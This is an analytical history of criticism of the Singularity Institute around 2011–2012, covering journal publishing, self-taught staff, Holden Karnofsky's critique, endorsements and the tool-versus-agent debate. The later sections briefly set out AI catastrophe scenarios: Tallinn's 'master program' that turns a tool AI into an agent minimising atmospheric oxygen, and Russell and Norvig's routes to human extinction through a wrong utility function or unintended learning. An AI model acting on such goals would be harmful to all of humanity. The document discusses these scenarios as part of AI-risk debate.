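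Muehlhauser's complaint about revisions does not fit well with what he had written in March, when he thought the hard part was finding and reading the literature before submission. The institute may also have been able to pay for the time. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". If "dozens and dozens" means fifty hours per paper, taking forty papers through review would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's time, or one more salary like Salamon's. By Muehlhauser's own account, the institute mainly lacked people who could turn emails and conversations into papers of any kind, and it would have needed them even if journals didn't exist.

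He also repeated four of his five reasons from March for publishing in journals, leaving out criticism. The omission was odd, because later in the same answers he explained that people have to get an intelligence explosion right before they can run any experiments on it. An experiment might expose a physicist's wrong theory, but the institute couldn't run one and depended on someone noticing the mistake.

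Muehlhauser's best argument was that people can find mistakes faster on a blog. He read out a passage from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery* about the Polymath Project. In January 2009 Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician with a Fields Medal, put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Seven hours later Jozsef Solymosi, of the University of British Columbia, posted the first comment, suggesting an easier variation. Jason Dyer, an Arizona high-school teacher, joined in fifteen minutes after that, and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, three minutes after Dyer. Over the next 37 days 27 people wrote 800 comments, totalling more than 170,000 words, and Gowers said he was confident they had solved his problem and a harder one that included it.

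"We've already done this at Singularity Institute!" Muehlhauser said of making research progress without journals. Yudkowsky had blogged about open problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and LessWrong readers had proposed solutions and improved on one another's. A workshop and a mailing list followed, and Muehlhauser said the list's members were still making original progress quite rapidly.

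In the LessWrong thread that grew out of quartz's question, a commenter reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory work a major advance. The commenter added that Chalmers was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to communicate it to academic decision theorists and philosophers.

The comparison with Polymath fails because Gowers's problem had a precise statement and an agreed standard for a solution. Two of the world's best mathematicians were also reading the comments, and the participants were in effect refereeing each other as they worked. Decision theorists disagree about what a good decision is, so a group may converge on an answer because it is right or because its members started from the same assumptions, and it takes people with other assumptions to tell the difference. The Polymath participants also spent months tidying up their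 proof, which the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, published in 2012 under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. They used the blog to find the proof more quickly and the journal to certify it, and Muehlhauser had given no reason why decision theorists couldn't do the same.

A reader responded that if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and philosophy, "then where is the progress?" The reader thought Yudkowsky's decision theory paper would benefit greatly from submission to a journal, but would have settled for more public drafts, which at least let people assess the work. Muehlhauser answered, "I couldn't agree more." He said he was always telling his colleagues to publish their research and was squeezing in hours to write survey papers himself, because nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly. By the end of 2011,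 he and his critics agreed that the institute should write its ideas up properly. They still disagreed about refereeing, but his arguments about delays and hoops did not justify leaving ideas unwritten.

### Vance against papers, Muehlhauser for them

In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, made a much broader case against academic papers as a place for discussion. She wrote that papers take months or years to come out, that most people outside universities can't get them, that virtually nobody reads most of them, and that they carry prestige only within a small part of society. She thought papers very rarely win philosophical arguments and could not think of one that had convinced her. She also argued that academia selects for conformity, that its moderation is strict and badly run, and that neither the LessWrong community nor its ideas had come out of it. Finally, she said papers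 broke a LessWrong rule against writing down a conclusion first and looking for arguments afterwards.

An experimental psychologist replied to that last point that a paper puts its conclusion at the top for the reader's convenience, and that the authors did the research before they wrote it. He also defended some of the conformity, saying that universities have to keep out crackpots and that any filter that does so will sometimes keep out a good strange idea as well. In his experience, academics discuss ideas at conferences and read papers to find out what other laboratories have done.

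Muehlhauser wrote that he no longer agreed with either of his own posts from 2011, and he did not side with Vance. He granted that almost all discussion of Friendly AI (FAI) took place outside journals. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano, and they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. "Nobody is waiting around for papers to come out to advance FAI theory," he wrote. Publication delays no longer bothered him because the institute put most of its papers online as soon as they were ready. He was also no longer bothered by the pressure to conform, because enough journals would accept the kind of work the institute produced.

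He now thought papers were useful for other reasons, all to do with persuading and informing people. Busy people use peer review to decide what to read, and famous scientists, who by his account receive a few new theories claiming to unify physics every month, need some filter. A paper saves explaining the same ideas to each newcomer in person. It also shows that the institute can do research, whereas telling people that "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" does not.

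But one of his reasons concerned the quality of the thinking. Writing a paper forced him to be clear and to connect each claim to the relevant evidence, so that readers could check it. He contrasted this with the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, where he thought every other paragraph had five possible interpretations and no references. Goertzel, who had to piece together the institute's argument, accepted its logic and rejected its premises. But a critic who has to reconstruct the argument may be refuting something that nobody at the institute believes.

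Vance asked which valuable people the papers had brought in. Muehlhauser, who was surveying people who worked on existential risk, said that many had been hugely influenced by Yudkowsky's two chapters in the Oxford collection or by Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. He could name only Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, both of whom had come through Bostrom, because he had not yet asked the others for permission. A commenter who had also become more interested through Bostrom's papers said that peer review played a part, but that the main attraction was that the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

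Vance doubted that peer review was what put sceptics off, and referred Muehlhauser to Yudkowsky's essay *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). Yudkowsky's example was Eric Drexler, whose critics responded to his description of a future nanotechnology by telling him to supply the technical details or come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years writing up the details and got the PhD, but in Yudkowsky's view this did not win the doubters over. Muehlhauser had used the same essay in December to reach a different conclusion. He agreed that the lack of a PhD on the staff wasn't most people's real objection, but thought "you don't publish enough research" might well be. Drexler's case doesn't settle which of them was right, but the reader who had asked where the progress was had also said what sort of evidence would help, and people who are only making excuses don't usually do that.

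Her better suggestion was that the institute could write well-organised blog posts with citations and skip the journals. Muehlhauser answered that this was harder than she imagined, that Yudkowsky in particular found it very difficult, and that anyone who had done that much work might as well submit the result. Whether submitting is worthwhile then depends on how much time it takes. Vance knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper accepted. Muehlhauser replied that students need particular journals for their careers and the institute did not, so if an editor demanded 30 hours of pointless revisions, it could go elsewhere. By then he had been through review with two book chapters. He found some of the feedback useful, ignored the rest, and said he ended up with "significantly improved papers". This largely undermines his own argument from December,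 when he had treated the hours after acceptance as waste.

Other readers thought the discipline would do Yudkowsky good. Somebody might already have had the same idea and worked it out in detail, and a proper literature search would save him from repeating the work. Wei Dai's experience with CEV had been a small example of this on the critics' side. One reader noted that academics prefer to cite journal articles. Another said that the institute would have to introduce an idea into academic discussion only once, because it can then survive there without its author.

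### Results too dangerous to publish

In 2011, Muehlhauser asked quartz what the question about rigour had meant. Quartz wanted to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI comparable to the standard works on causality and the theory of computation, a goal that had little to do with journals. Muehlhauser liked the idea but thought the textbook shouldn't explain how to build a highly dangerous AI, for the same reason that most people wouldn't want a scientist to publish instructions for making an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

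The qualification is reasonable and applies to blog posts as much as to journals, but its scope is unclear. One commenter predicted that the institute would regard most real progress as too dangerous to release. Another cited Shulman as writing that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release anything he considered relevant to building AGI. A third saw a problem for an institute that needs people to take it seriously but can't show them why they should. "Secrecy and a perceived lack of rigour seem likely to go hand in hand," this commenter wrote, and from outside, the secrecy also made an actual lack of rigour more likely.

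Bayes' rule shows what an outsider can conclude. Let $G$ mean that a group is making good progress, $N$ that it is not, and $S$ that it publishes nothing:

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(N \mid S)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid N)}$$

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a research group is successful. A group with no results has nothing to publish, so it is certain to be silent. If a successful group would publish nothing only 20% of the time, silence cuts the odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. If a successful group would publish nothing 90% of the time because its results are dangerous, the probability falls only to about 47%. A policy of secrecy can therefore excuse the group's silence, but it gives the outsider no reason to trust the group more, and leaves their opinion roughly where it started.

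That opinion needs a basis, and another commenter suggested that the institute could show rigour on the subjects it was free to discuss, as evidence of how it handled the rest. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to release, and pointed out that he was writing a public list of open problems in Friendly AI. A few trusted specialists could also have read the secret material in confidence, as happens with weapons research. Secrecy could not explain why CEV and *Timeless Decision Theory* had never been refereed, since anyone could already download both.

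## Self-taught staff and the demand for achievements

People who can't judge a piece of research often judge the researcher instead, and the institute's researchers were easy to criticize. Its main thinker had left school at about twelve, and the executive director it appointed in November 2011 had arrived that spring as an intern. Some critics looked no further than these backgrounds. Karnofsky, who made the most careful case against the staff's competence, paid little attention to degrees and asked what they had accomplished.

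### What training the staff had

Yudkowsky described his education in a series of videos, which a LessWrong reader later typed up as *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*. He finished grade school, but by then he "just couldn't handle the system". His ability to get things done had collapsed around puberty, and he thought depression might be one word for it. He read whatever interested him until he was 15 or 16, when he decided to work on creating smarter-than-human intelligence. He studied some neuroscience and then programming. He also studied some business because he was considering a start-up to fund the AI work, though he was later very glad he hadn't founded one. He studied probability theory, decision theory and statistics last.

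He made no great claims for this method and said he had "just winged it". Ten years after founding the institute, he felt he didn't know enough to do the job, and he planned to take time off after his book to study the mathematics he expected to need. The only formal measurements he could offer were childhood tests. One put his IQ at 143 when he was about 12, and another put him at the 99.9998th percentile, though he thought this one was poorly standardised.

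Yudkowsky also made the sensible point that programmers can find jobs without a master's degree because other people can look at their code and see whether they are any good. A self-taught programmer's mistakes are also easier to notice, since a faulty program usually fails when run. A self-taught theorist of Friendly AI has neither advantage. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he had plenty of friends in academia but didn't work within it, that he was not a PhD and nobody should call him "Dr. Yudkowsky", and that for some reason he wrote "extremely slowly in formal mode".

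In the December 2011 video, Muehlhauser described his own rise to encourage others to apply. When he lived in Los Angeles, he had assumed he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, until Helm talked him into it over Skype. Within nine months of first contacting the institute, he was running it. One reader asked whether having a former intern as director would look bad. Muehlhauser said he wasn't worried, because the institute had no "pay your dues" requirement and length of service was irrelevant. He had never managed anything before, but the institute knew his work. When it asked donors that summer to fund a research post for him, it cited his LessWrong articles, the rationality classes he had taught and a book chapter that Springer had accepted.

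The complaint goes too far in generalizing from these two men to the whole staff. According to the futurist site World Transformed, Shulman has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at a law firm and a hedge fund before he joined. De Blanc has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Temple University and won a mathematics award in 2006, according to the *Advisory Board* profiles on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, another charity. According to his profile there, Vassar studied biochemistry at Penn State from the age of 16, worked in several biology laboratories and at the US standards agency NIST, and later studied economics and business. The profile mentions no degree. Goertzel, the director of research until 2010, has a doctorate in mathematics. Alex Vermeer, who joined in 2012, has an engineering degree, according to MIRI.

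The staff had a fair amount of education, but by 2011 they lacked research training, since Goertzel had left and none of those remaining had a PhD. This complaint is narrower, but it matters more in a subject like theirs, where nobody can run an experiment and most of the correction a researcher gets is criticism from other people. Supervisors and examiners spend years criticizing a doctoral student's work.

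In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky argued that people hear "superintelligence", think of science fiction or a doomsday cult, reject the idea at once, and only afterwards settle on his lack of a PhD as the reason. He pointed out that nobody mentioned the missing degree when he wrote about human rationality. If he got a PhD, he expected the same people to tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. He guessed that it would take something like a Nobel Prize for credentials alone to start overcoming a stranger's first impression. The first commenter replied that there need not be a single true objection, because an estimate can reasonably depend on whether an author has a PhD, whether people with PhDs have reviewed the claims, and what they concluded. The commenter also advised him to care much less about average readers than about experts who could build on his work.

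Yudkowsky is probably right about most strangers, but his explanation doesn't fit Karnofsky, who wasn't put off by the strange idea. Karnofsky told the institute that he accepted many of its controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he wasn't convinced that it had the right people.

### Karnofsky's argument

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky said he saw little he would call "impressive", meaning something many people have tried to do and few have managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. He wanted these as evidence about the staff, not because he thought the institute's mission required them. His opinion of the institute depended on whether the staff had "rare insights, capabilities, and general rationality".

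The staff's ability would matter much less if the stakes alone justified a donation. Some supporters had made this argument to Karnofsky, saying the project was worth funding even with an infinitesimal probability of success. He rejected it, and Murray said the institute did too. Both therefore needed some reason to think that this particular team had a decent chance.

Karnofsky's reasoning can go into five lines, the third of which he left unstated:

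1. The institute is worth funding only if its people have unusual ability, because nobody has done this work before and a donor can't fall back on a proven method.
2. People with unusual ability can usually turn it into achievements that outsiders recognise.
3. The institute's people have had a fair chance to do that.
4. They have few such achievements.
5. A donor should therefore doubt that they have unusual ability, and wait.

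Staff could meet this test without a degree. A PhD would count as some evidence of achievement, since many people start one and don't finish, but self-taught staff with a successful product would do better than PhDs with no other achievements. Murray called the position "a fair perspective as an outsider" and said that trying to publish in academic journals was one way the institute was working to prove itself.

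Fifteen months later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky still saw no qualifications or achievements that suited the staff to their task. He added that the institute resisted feedback loops, which show an organization fairly quickly whether it is doing well, as when a shop that sells bad bread loses customers. A charity that does bad research can go on for years if its donors like it, so Karnofsky wanted charities to create tests for themselves, and he thought this one had passed up its opportunities to do so. He had not seen the institute admit that its achievements fell short or explain what it would change. The strategic plan and the new monthly reports were an improvement, but a goal such as "publish more papers" was too vague for anyone to say that the institute had missed it.

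The other charge was that the institute and its supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. Supporters had referred him to the Sequences, most of which he had read. He enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to pleasant and accurate essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that their author could play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He also criticized the institute using Yudkowsky's own warning to be careful whenever you find yourself defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

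Karnofsky thought this overconfidence was already doing damage. When the institute failed to persuade outsiders, it seemed to him to blame their inferior rationality instead of improving its arguments. He also thought it was too quick to hire, and listen to, people who already shared its assumptions, and that it trusted untested theories too much.

His qualifications had also become part of the argument. In 2011 he had given his opinions on AI very little weight, and various supporters of the institute had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. After many long discussions, he decided that the objections were relevant. Supporters who told him he wasn't qualified to object were in an awkward position, because they disliked it when people said the same of Yudkowsky.

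### Changes of direction and commercial work

Murray said the institute had kept changing direction, and gave Flare as an example. This explains the lack of achievements only in the early years, since the institute had dropped Flare eight years before the interview. Flare also can't show that its designer would have designed a successful language, because he dropped it before people adopted it. Karnofsky replied that he completely understood changing course, but would keep waiting for the achievements even if there were good reasons they hadn't come.

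Murray was wary of patents and products for the same reason the staff avoided publishing general knowledge about AGI. Karnofsky answered that people with unique insights into AGI should be able to develop something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. He said this would bring in money and prestige, and that customers would soon tell the institute if the product didn't work. Murray said the institute disagreed but was still discussing the question.

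By July 2012 the institute had a different answer. Muehlhauser wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the staff had often considered commercial products, but these would generally be "large distractions" from the institute's core mission. He thought such products made more sense for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the training organisation the institute had helped launch.

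Distraction is a much better reason than danger for not building such software. Google and other companies already had large teams working on speech and translation, and five theorists with half a million dollars a year could hardly have competed without giving up their theory. If they had tried and failed, a donor would have learned little about whether they could work out what goals to give a machine. Karnofsky's suggestion makes more sense as a question about why people who supposedly understood intelligence unusually well had never used that understanding to produce even a small useful program. The institute could fairly answer that it was studying which goals a machine should have and how to keep them fixed, and that this knowledge doesn't improve translation software.

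But there were easier ways to test the institute's work than building a product, as Muehlhauser more or less admitted. He agreed that the institute should use tight feedback loops "wherever feasible", and said this was particularly hard for a group doing long-term forecasting, because a thirty-year forecast can't be checked quickly. But he also noted that FHI did the same kind of work and still had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards for Bostrom. If FHI could find outsiders to assess its work, the long wait for an intelligence explosion can't be the main reason the Singularity Institute hadn't done so.

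### The claim to superior rationality

Yudkowsky's answer to a question in the 2010 videos is a good example of the attitude that bothered Karnofsky. Asked how his attempt to create rationalists was going, he described a recent meeting about a problem that gives no immediate feedback when you say something stupid. He said the people from outside LessWrong immediately proposed complicated policies, while the LessWrong people held off, tried to understand the problem and broke it into pieces. According to Yudkowsky, this one difference separated the people who could make progress on the problem from those who couldn't.

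He didn't say that anyone went on to solve it. He also identified the better thinkers by a habit that his essays recommend, so the comparison was likely to favour his readers. It may be a good habit, but a fairer test would have had somebody else judge the answers without knowing who gave them.

In the same videos he warned that if people suddenly put billions of dollars into Friendly AI, they would mostly get noise, because very few people can work on a problem when they don't find out immediately whether they were wrong. Karnofsky could have agreed with this, but he asked how the institute knew that its own staff were among those few.

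Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood the word "rationality". He wrote that in cognitive science, rationality predicts success only if other things are equal and, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, that it does so weakly. He said that inheriting a billion dollars or, failing that, growing up with an excellent work ethic would lead to success more reliably. He read Yudkowsky's line about the heap of utility as advice never to envy another person's choices, which still allows envy of their money, intelligence or self-discipline.

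A made-up figure shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose the correlation between rationality and success is 0.2, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. If the relationship is linear, the expected success of a person whose rationality is $R$ is

$$E[S \mid R] = 0.2 \times R$$

A person two standard deviations above average in rationality, roughly the top 2%, would on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in success, or at about the 66th percentile. So a very rational group could easily have an ordinary record, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect rationality by itself to produce wealth and prizes.

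The same figure also weakens the institute's case. Karnofsky wanted to know whether its staff were likely to succeed at something extremely difficult. If rationality adds so little to the chance of success, being unusually rational is a poor reason to expect them to succeed. Muehlhauser still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but the reply removed Karnofsky's way of checking this and offered no other measurement.

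He conceded that people at the institute "have often overestimated their own rationality, myself included", and that its leaders had many times been quite irrational about running the organisation. He helped launch CFAR partly because he thought the institute's own people needed to become more rational.

### The evidence from management

Muehlhauser had gone into more detail two months earlier, in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Before September 2011, the institute had no working donor database and no strategic plan. It had ignored its accountant's recommendations and hardly tracked what its major projects cost. When Muehlhauser became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that the institute had never asked them for advice. He wrote that the remedies were all in a beginner's guide to running a non-profit, and that the obstacle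 to many of them had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he started as an intern, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it. He had hoped that other people would run it while he worked on Friendly AI or wrote the Sequences, but they hadn't succeeded either. The institute had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because it had the money to take risks on people. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had read the beginner's guide in 2000, when he was founding the institute, so ignorance of the standard advice was not the only problem. Muehlhauser later added that a conversation with Yudkowsky had raised his opinion of Yudkowsky's rationality, because several of the mistakes no longer looked easy to foresee.

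For Karnofsky's purposes this is better evidence than the missing patents. Nobody knows how to make a Friendly AI, so a competent team might well fail at it, but thousands of small charities keep a list of their donors. Someone with long experience of non-profits commented that the institute was quite normal. Many charities, the commenter said, start as a group of enthusiasts and take years to become properly run, and everyone feels stupid afterwards. That is a decent defence of most small charities, but a weak one for a charity whose supporters claimed special insight into how to think. Karnofsky had also never said that the institute was worse run than average.

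It is harder to tell whether the institute's bad management reflected on its research. One reader asked how likely it was that the institute, having neglected the basics in a field with good introductory books, was also neglecting them wherever it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another doubted that the two were closely related, and many good mathematicians do keep poor accounts. But the institute had shown a similar habit in its research, most obviously in the CEV paper, which had no citations. As director, Muehlhauser read what the experts said, consulted people who had solved the problem before and followed their advice, which is much the same approach that most doctoral programmes would recommend.

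### The case for hiring people without credentials

Muehlhauser's appointment is also the best argument for the institute's way of hiring. A cautious board would not have given the job to a newcomer with no management experience, and he turned out to be good at it. Karnofsky thought he and Helm were an improvement, particularly because they seemed interested in transparency and in testing their own rationality. One commenter said that very few established organisations would have given so much power to an untrained intern.

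Bostrom thought this freedom was one of the institute's advantages. Muehlhauser quoted him as saying that the institute was more flexible than a university group because it was not part of a big bureaucracy, "so they can more easily hire people with non-standard backgrounds". Bostrom worked at a university himself and had a long list of publications, so he was not defending his own credentials. He also said that a university was a much better place for getting academics and policy-makers to listen.

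The institute also had little choice. Muehlhauser wrote that it needed people who could do the research, would accept a charity's salary and were willing to give up a university career. A computer scientist with a new doctorate could earn far more in industry, or stay at a university and do work that would lead to a permanent post. Requiring a PhD as well would have excluded Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser and probably attracted very few people to replace them.

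An employer who ignores degrees needs another way to judge candidates. The institute used visiting fellowships, which Yudkowsky described as a chance to find out whether the visitor could do the work, and how well. Such trials are a good way to hire, often better than reading a list of qualifications, provided that the evaluators can recognise good work.

Karnofsky's worry about hiring people with the same assumptions has some force here. According to a commenter who had seen the fellows programme from the inside, its internal scoring system gave points for writing conference papers and for "karma", the votes that LessWrong readers give to one another's posts. Conference papers at least had to satisfy outsiders, but karma rewarded people for impressing readers who already liked Yudkowsky's essays. The commenter said the system gave no points for finding and making improvements to the organisation,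 and that when they first offered to help run the institute, someone there told them they were "too competent" for that and should do something more useful, such as starting another business.

Even fewer people could judge candidates for the central research. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that if a meteor hit him, Marcello Herreshoff, his main collaborator on Friendly AI, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who could take over at the time, "or I'd be working with them". An unconventional employer can rely on only one or two people to assess a candidate if those people are right, but outsiders can't check whether they are, so Karnofsky asked for achievements.

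### When missing achievements count against a group

Failing to achieve something is evidence of inability only if you have tried. Suppose an able group has a chance $q$ of success each time it makes a serious attempt at something impressive, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it has nothing to show after $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-q)^n$$

Suppose $q$ is 20% for an able group and 2% for an ordinary one, and a donor initially thinks the two are equally likely. After one failed attempt, the probability that the group is able drops from 50% to about 45%. After ten failed attempts, it is about 12%.

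The Singularity Institute appeared to have made few attempts at the kind of achievement its critics demanded. It had started a programming language and dropped it, had never tried to sell software, and by early 2011 was only beginning to try to publish in academic journals. Most of the papers it sent to small conferences had been modest successes. Its lack of notable achievements was therefore weak evidence that the staff lacked ability. The weakest step in Karnofsky's February 2011 argument is his unstated assumption that they had had a fair chance.

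His May 2012 argument doesn't need that step. If a group has made hardly any attempts in eleven years, a donor can ask why. Possible answers include "resistance to feedback loops", a lack of money and a busy schedule. Without attempts, nobody had evidence of the staff's ability either way, so the institute's supporters could not use the lack of attempts to excuse its record and also expect donors to take that ability on trust.

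Youth is a partial excuse. Most of the people who wrote the papers of 2009 and 2010 were at the start of their careers, when few researchers have done anything impressive, and Muehlhauser had been at the institute for only a few months when he took over. The excuse is weaker for Yudkowsky, who was 31 when Karnofsky interviewed Murray and had been working on AI since before the institute existed. That is longer than most people need for a doctorate and a first research job, though he spent several of those years on the Sequences.

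The institute's small size explains why it didn't have several big successes at once, and its unusual goal explains why it had no patents. Neither explains why nobody had asked a specialist journal to referee a mathematical result such as de Blanc's. That would have taken little effort compared with developing a product, and it would have tested a skill close to the one the institute said it needed. A rejection with reasons would also have been useful, at least to the authors.

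The institute also had one achievement that met Karnofsky's own test, which was to succeed at something many people try and few manage. A great many people write fan fiction and blogs, and very few find a large audience. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had become the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and said that it accounted for perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money raised in the institute's matching appeal of summer 2011. This was a real achievement for Yudkowsky, who never attended high school, though Karnofsky would have been right to answer that it showed a talent for writing and not for mathematics or building AI. It also suggests that Yudkowsky could do remarkable things when he worked in public and got weekly feedback from readers.

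### From schooling to track record

Descriptions of Yudkowsky still routinely mentioned his lack of schooling after the institute had changed its name and research programme. Introducing a 2016 interview in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that Yudkowsky's writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact". He meant this partly as praise. In the same paragraph he called Yudkowsky "stubbornly original" and credited one of his essays with helping him understand Bayes's theorem, or at least feel that he did. Horgan found Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines preposterous, but he connected the lack of schooling only to the tone of the writing.

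Some later critics looked at how Yudkowsky's predictions had turned out instead of at his schooling. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much others should defer to him about the danger from AI. Its author accepts that many people justifiably give him extra weight because he developed many of the early arguments and has thought about the subject for so long. But the author also points to a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology, at least one from each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and says that he hasn't obviously learned from them. The author concludes that the two considerations at least balance out, and that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

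A record of predictions is a much better guide to someone's forecasts than a degree, because it measures the same skill. The sample is still small, and a critic who chooses the examples can make most forecasters look bad. But Karnofsky had asked for this kind of evidence in 2011 and couldn't get it, and Yudkowsky could answer criticism of his record, unlike criticism of his leaving school at twelve, by pointing to predictions that came true.

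## What academics made of the institute

Donors who couldn't judge the institute's research themselves could ask what experts thought of it. In November 2011, the LessWrong reader quartz claimed that "essentially no academics" believed the institute did high-quality research, referring mainly to AI researchers. Yudkowsky had just said in a Singularity Summit talk that most of what people need to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI. If so, AI and machine learning researchers should have been able to recognise good research by the institute, and as far as quartz could tell they hadn't. Quartz thought the institute's publications, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, were mostly high-level arguments that fell short of that standard.

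The economist James Miller disagreed. He was writing a book about the Singularity, had read most of Yudkowsky's work and ended his game theory classes with some of it. When someone asked which research he had examined closely enough to call high-quality, he named Yudkowsky's writings and two papers by Shulman, one on how hard AI is to build and one on arms races.

Shulman gave the fullest answer from the institute's side. He listed Miller, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had all said that the institute's work helped their own, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had reportedly praised its decision theory work. Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, had said he benefited greatly from talking to the staff. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that the institute was "not well integrated with academia", but he thought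 they were "not negligible".

Taken literally, then, quartz's claim was wrong. But Shulman's list consists of philosophers, an economist and one computer scientist, and Muehlhauser himself described Omohundro as associated with the institute. The list includes no machine learning researcher from outside the institute's circle, the kind of person quartz had asked about.

### Why Karnofsky wanted endorsements

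In the part of his 2012 critique that a LessWrong reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky similarly gave "lack of impressive endorsements" as one reason to doubt the institute's competence. Because its claims had such enormous implications, he thought it should have won better support if it had argued them well.

Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits, and they seemed to him to disagree with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, without caring much about Friendly AI theory. He said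 that clear public statements from them in favour of the theory would change his mind somewhat.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a personal account published in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, he explained why endorsements had mattered so much to him. For years he had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he considered the silence of people with relevant expertise the most important fact about it. He assumed that the more important a subject is, the more likely it is that some community of recognised experts studies it. If those experts said nothing about the institute's claims, he reasoned, they probably had strong arguments against them that they weren't bothering to write down, and he didn't need to know what those arguments were.

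In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and the emails that followed it, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed an AI that would work something like Google Maps, which gives directions but doesn't drive the car. A very powerful program could likewise report what would happen if people took various actions and leave the choice to them. Karnofsky later called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own goals, and he thought that people who had tools would have little use for a theory of Friendliness.

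Tallinn answered that such a system was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do and then did it. His example was a program that asked which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that connecting a master program would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He tried the tool idea on friends in technical fields, who often found it intuitive. None of the institute's supporters gave him what he considered a good reason to expect agents instead. By 2012 his best guess was that computer scientists ignored the institute because of something like the tool argument.

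Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and had a different objection. He thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that the concepts most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what people imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. He also wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant after a few more years of research at companies such as Google and Facebook.

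In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser wrote that Karnofsky's complaint about endorsements was "generally true", despite three celebrity endorsements on the institute's new donation page. He added that, to his knowledge, the institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements but was now starting to. One LessWrong reader doubted that this was wise, and thought that relying on a few big names for credibility had the same drawbacks as relying on a few big donors for money.

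The same reply quotes a better answer from Yudkowsky to the question of why nobody at the institute had dealt with tool AI. He said everyone had a different obvious solution. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity. Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had each written that Friendly AI was silly because the answer was something else. Yudkowsky named several leading AGI researchers, including Demis Hassabis, and said none of them thought the obvious answer was tool AI.

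This counts against Karnofsky's theory, because experts who shared a decisive objection would presumably all have given it. It doesn't help the institute much either, since several people who had looked at its programme thought it was a mistake.

### The textbook, Chalmers, Looks and a dissertation

The institute's supporters tended to count any researcher's agreement that advanced AI is dangerous as support for the institute, even though that researcher might not accept its explanation of the danger, or might accept the explanation but not think highly of its research.

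The evidence they cited most was the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, dated 2010. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book. A section near the end covers six risks of AI. Five of them, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each, and the end of the human race gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig describe three ways this could happen:

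- The AI misjudges the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
- Its designers give it the wrong utility function, the measure it tries to make as large as possible. An AI that minimises human suffering could do so by killing everyone.
- Its learning process turns it into something nobody intended. The authors consider this the most serious case, and here they quote Good on the intelligence explosion and summarise Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

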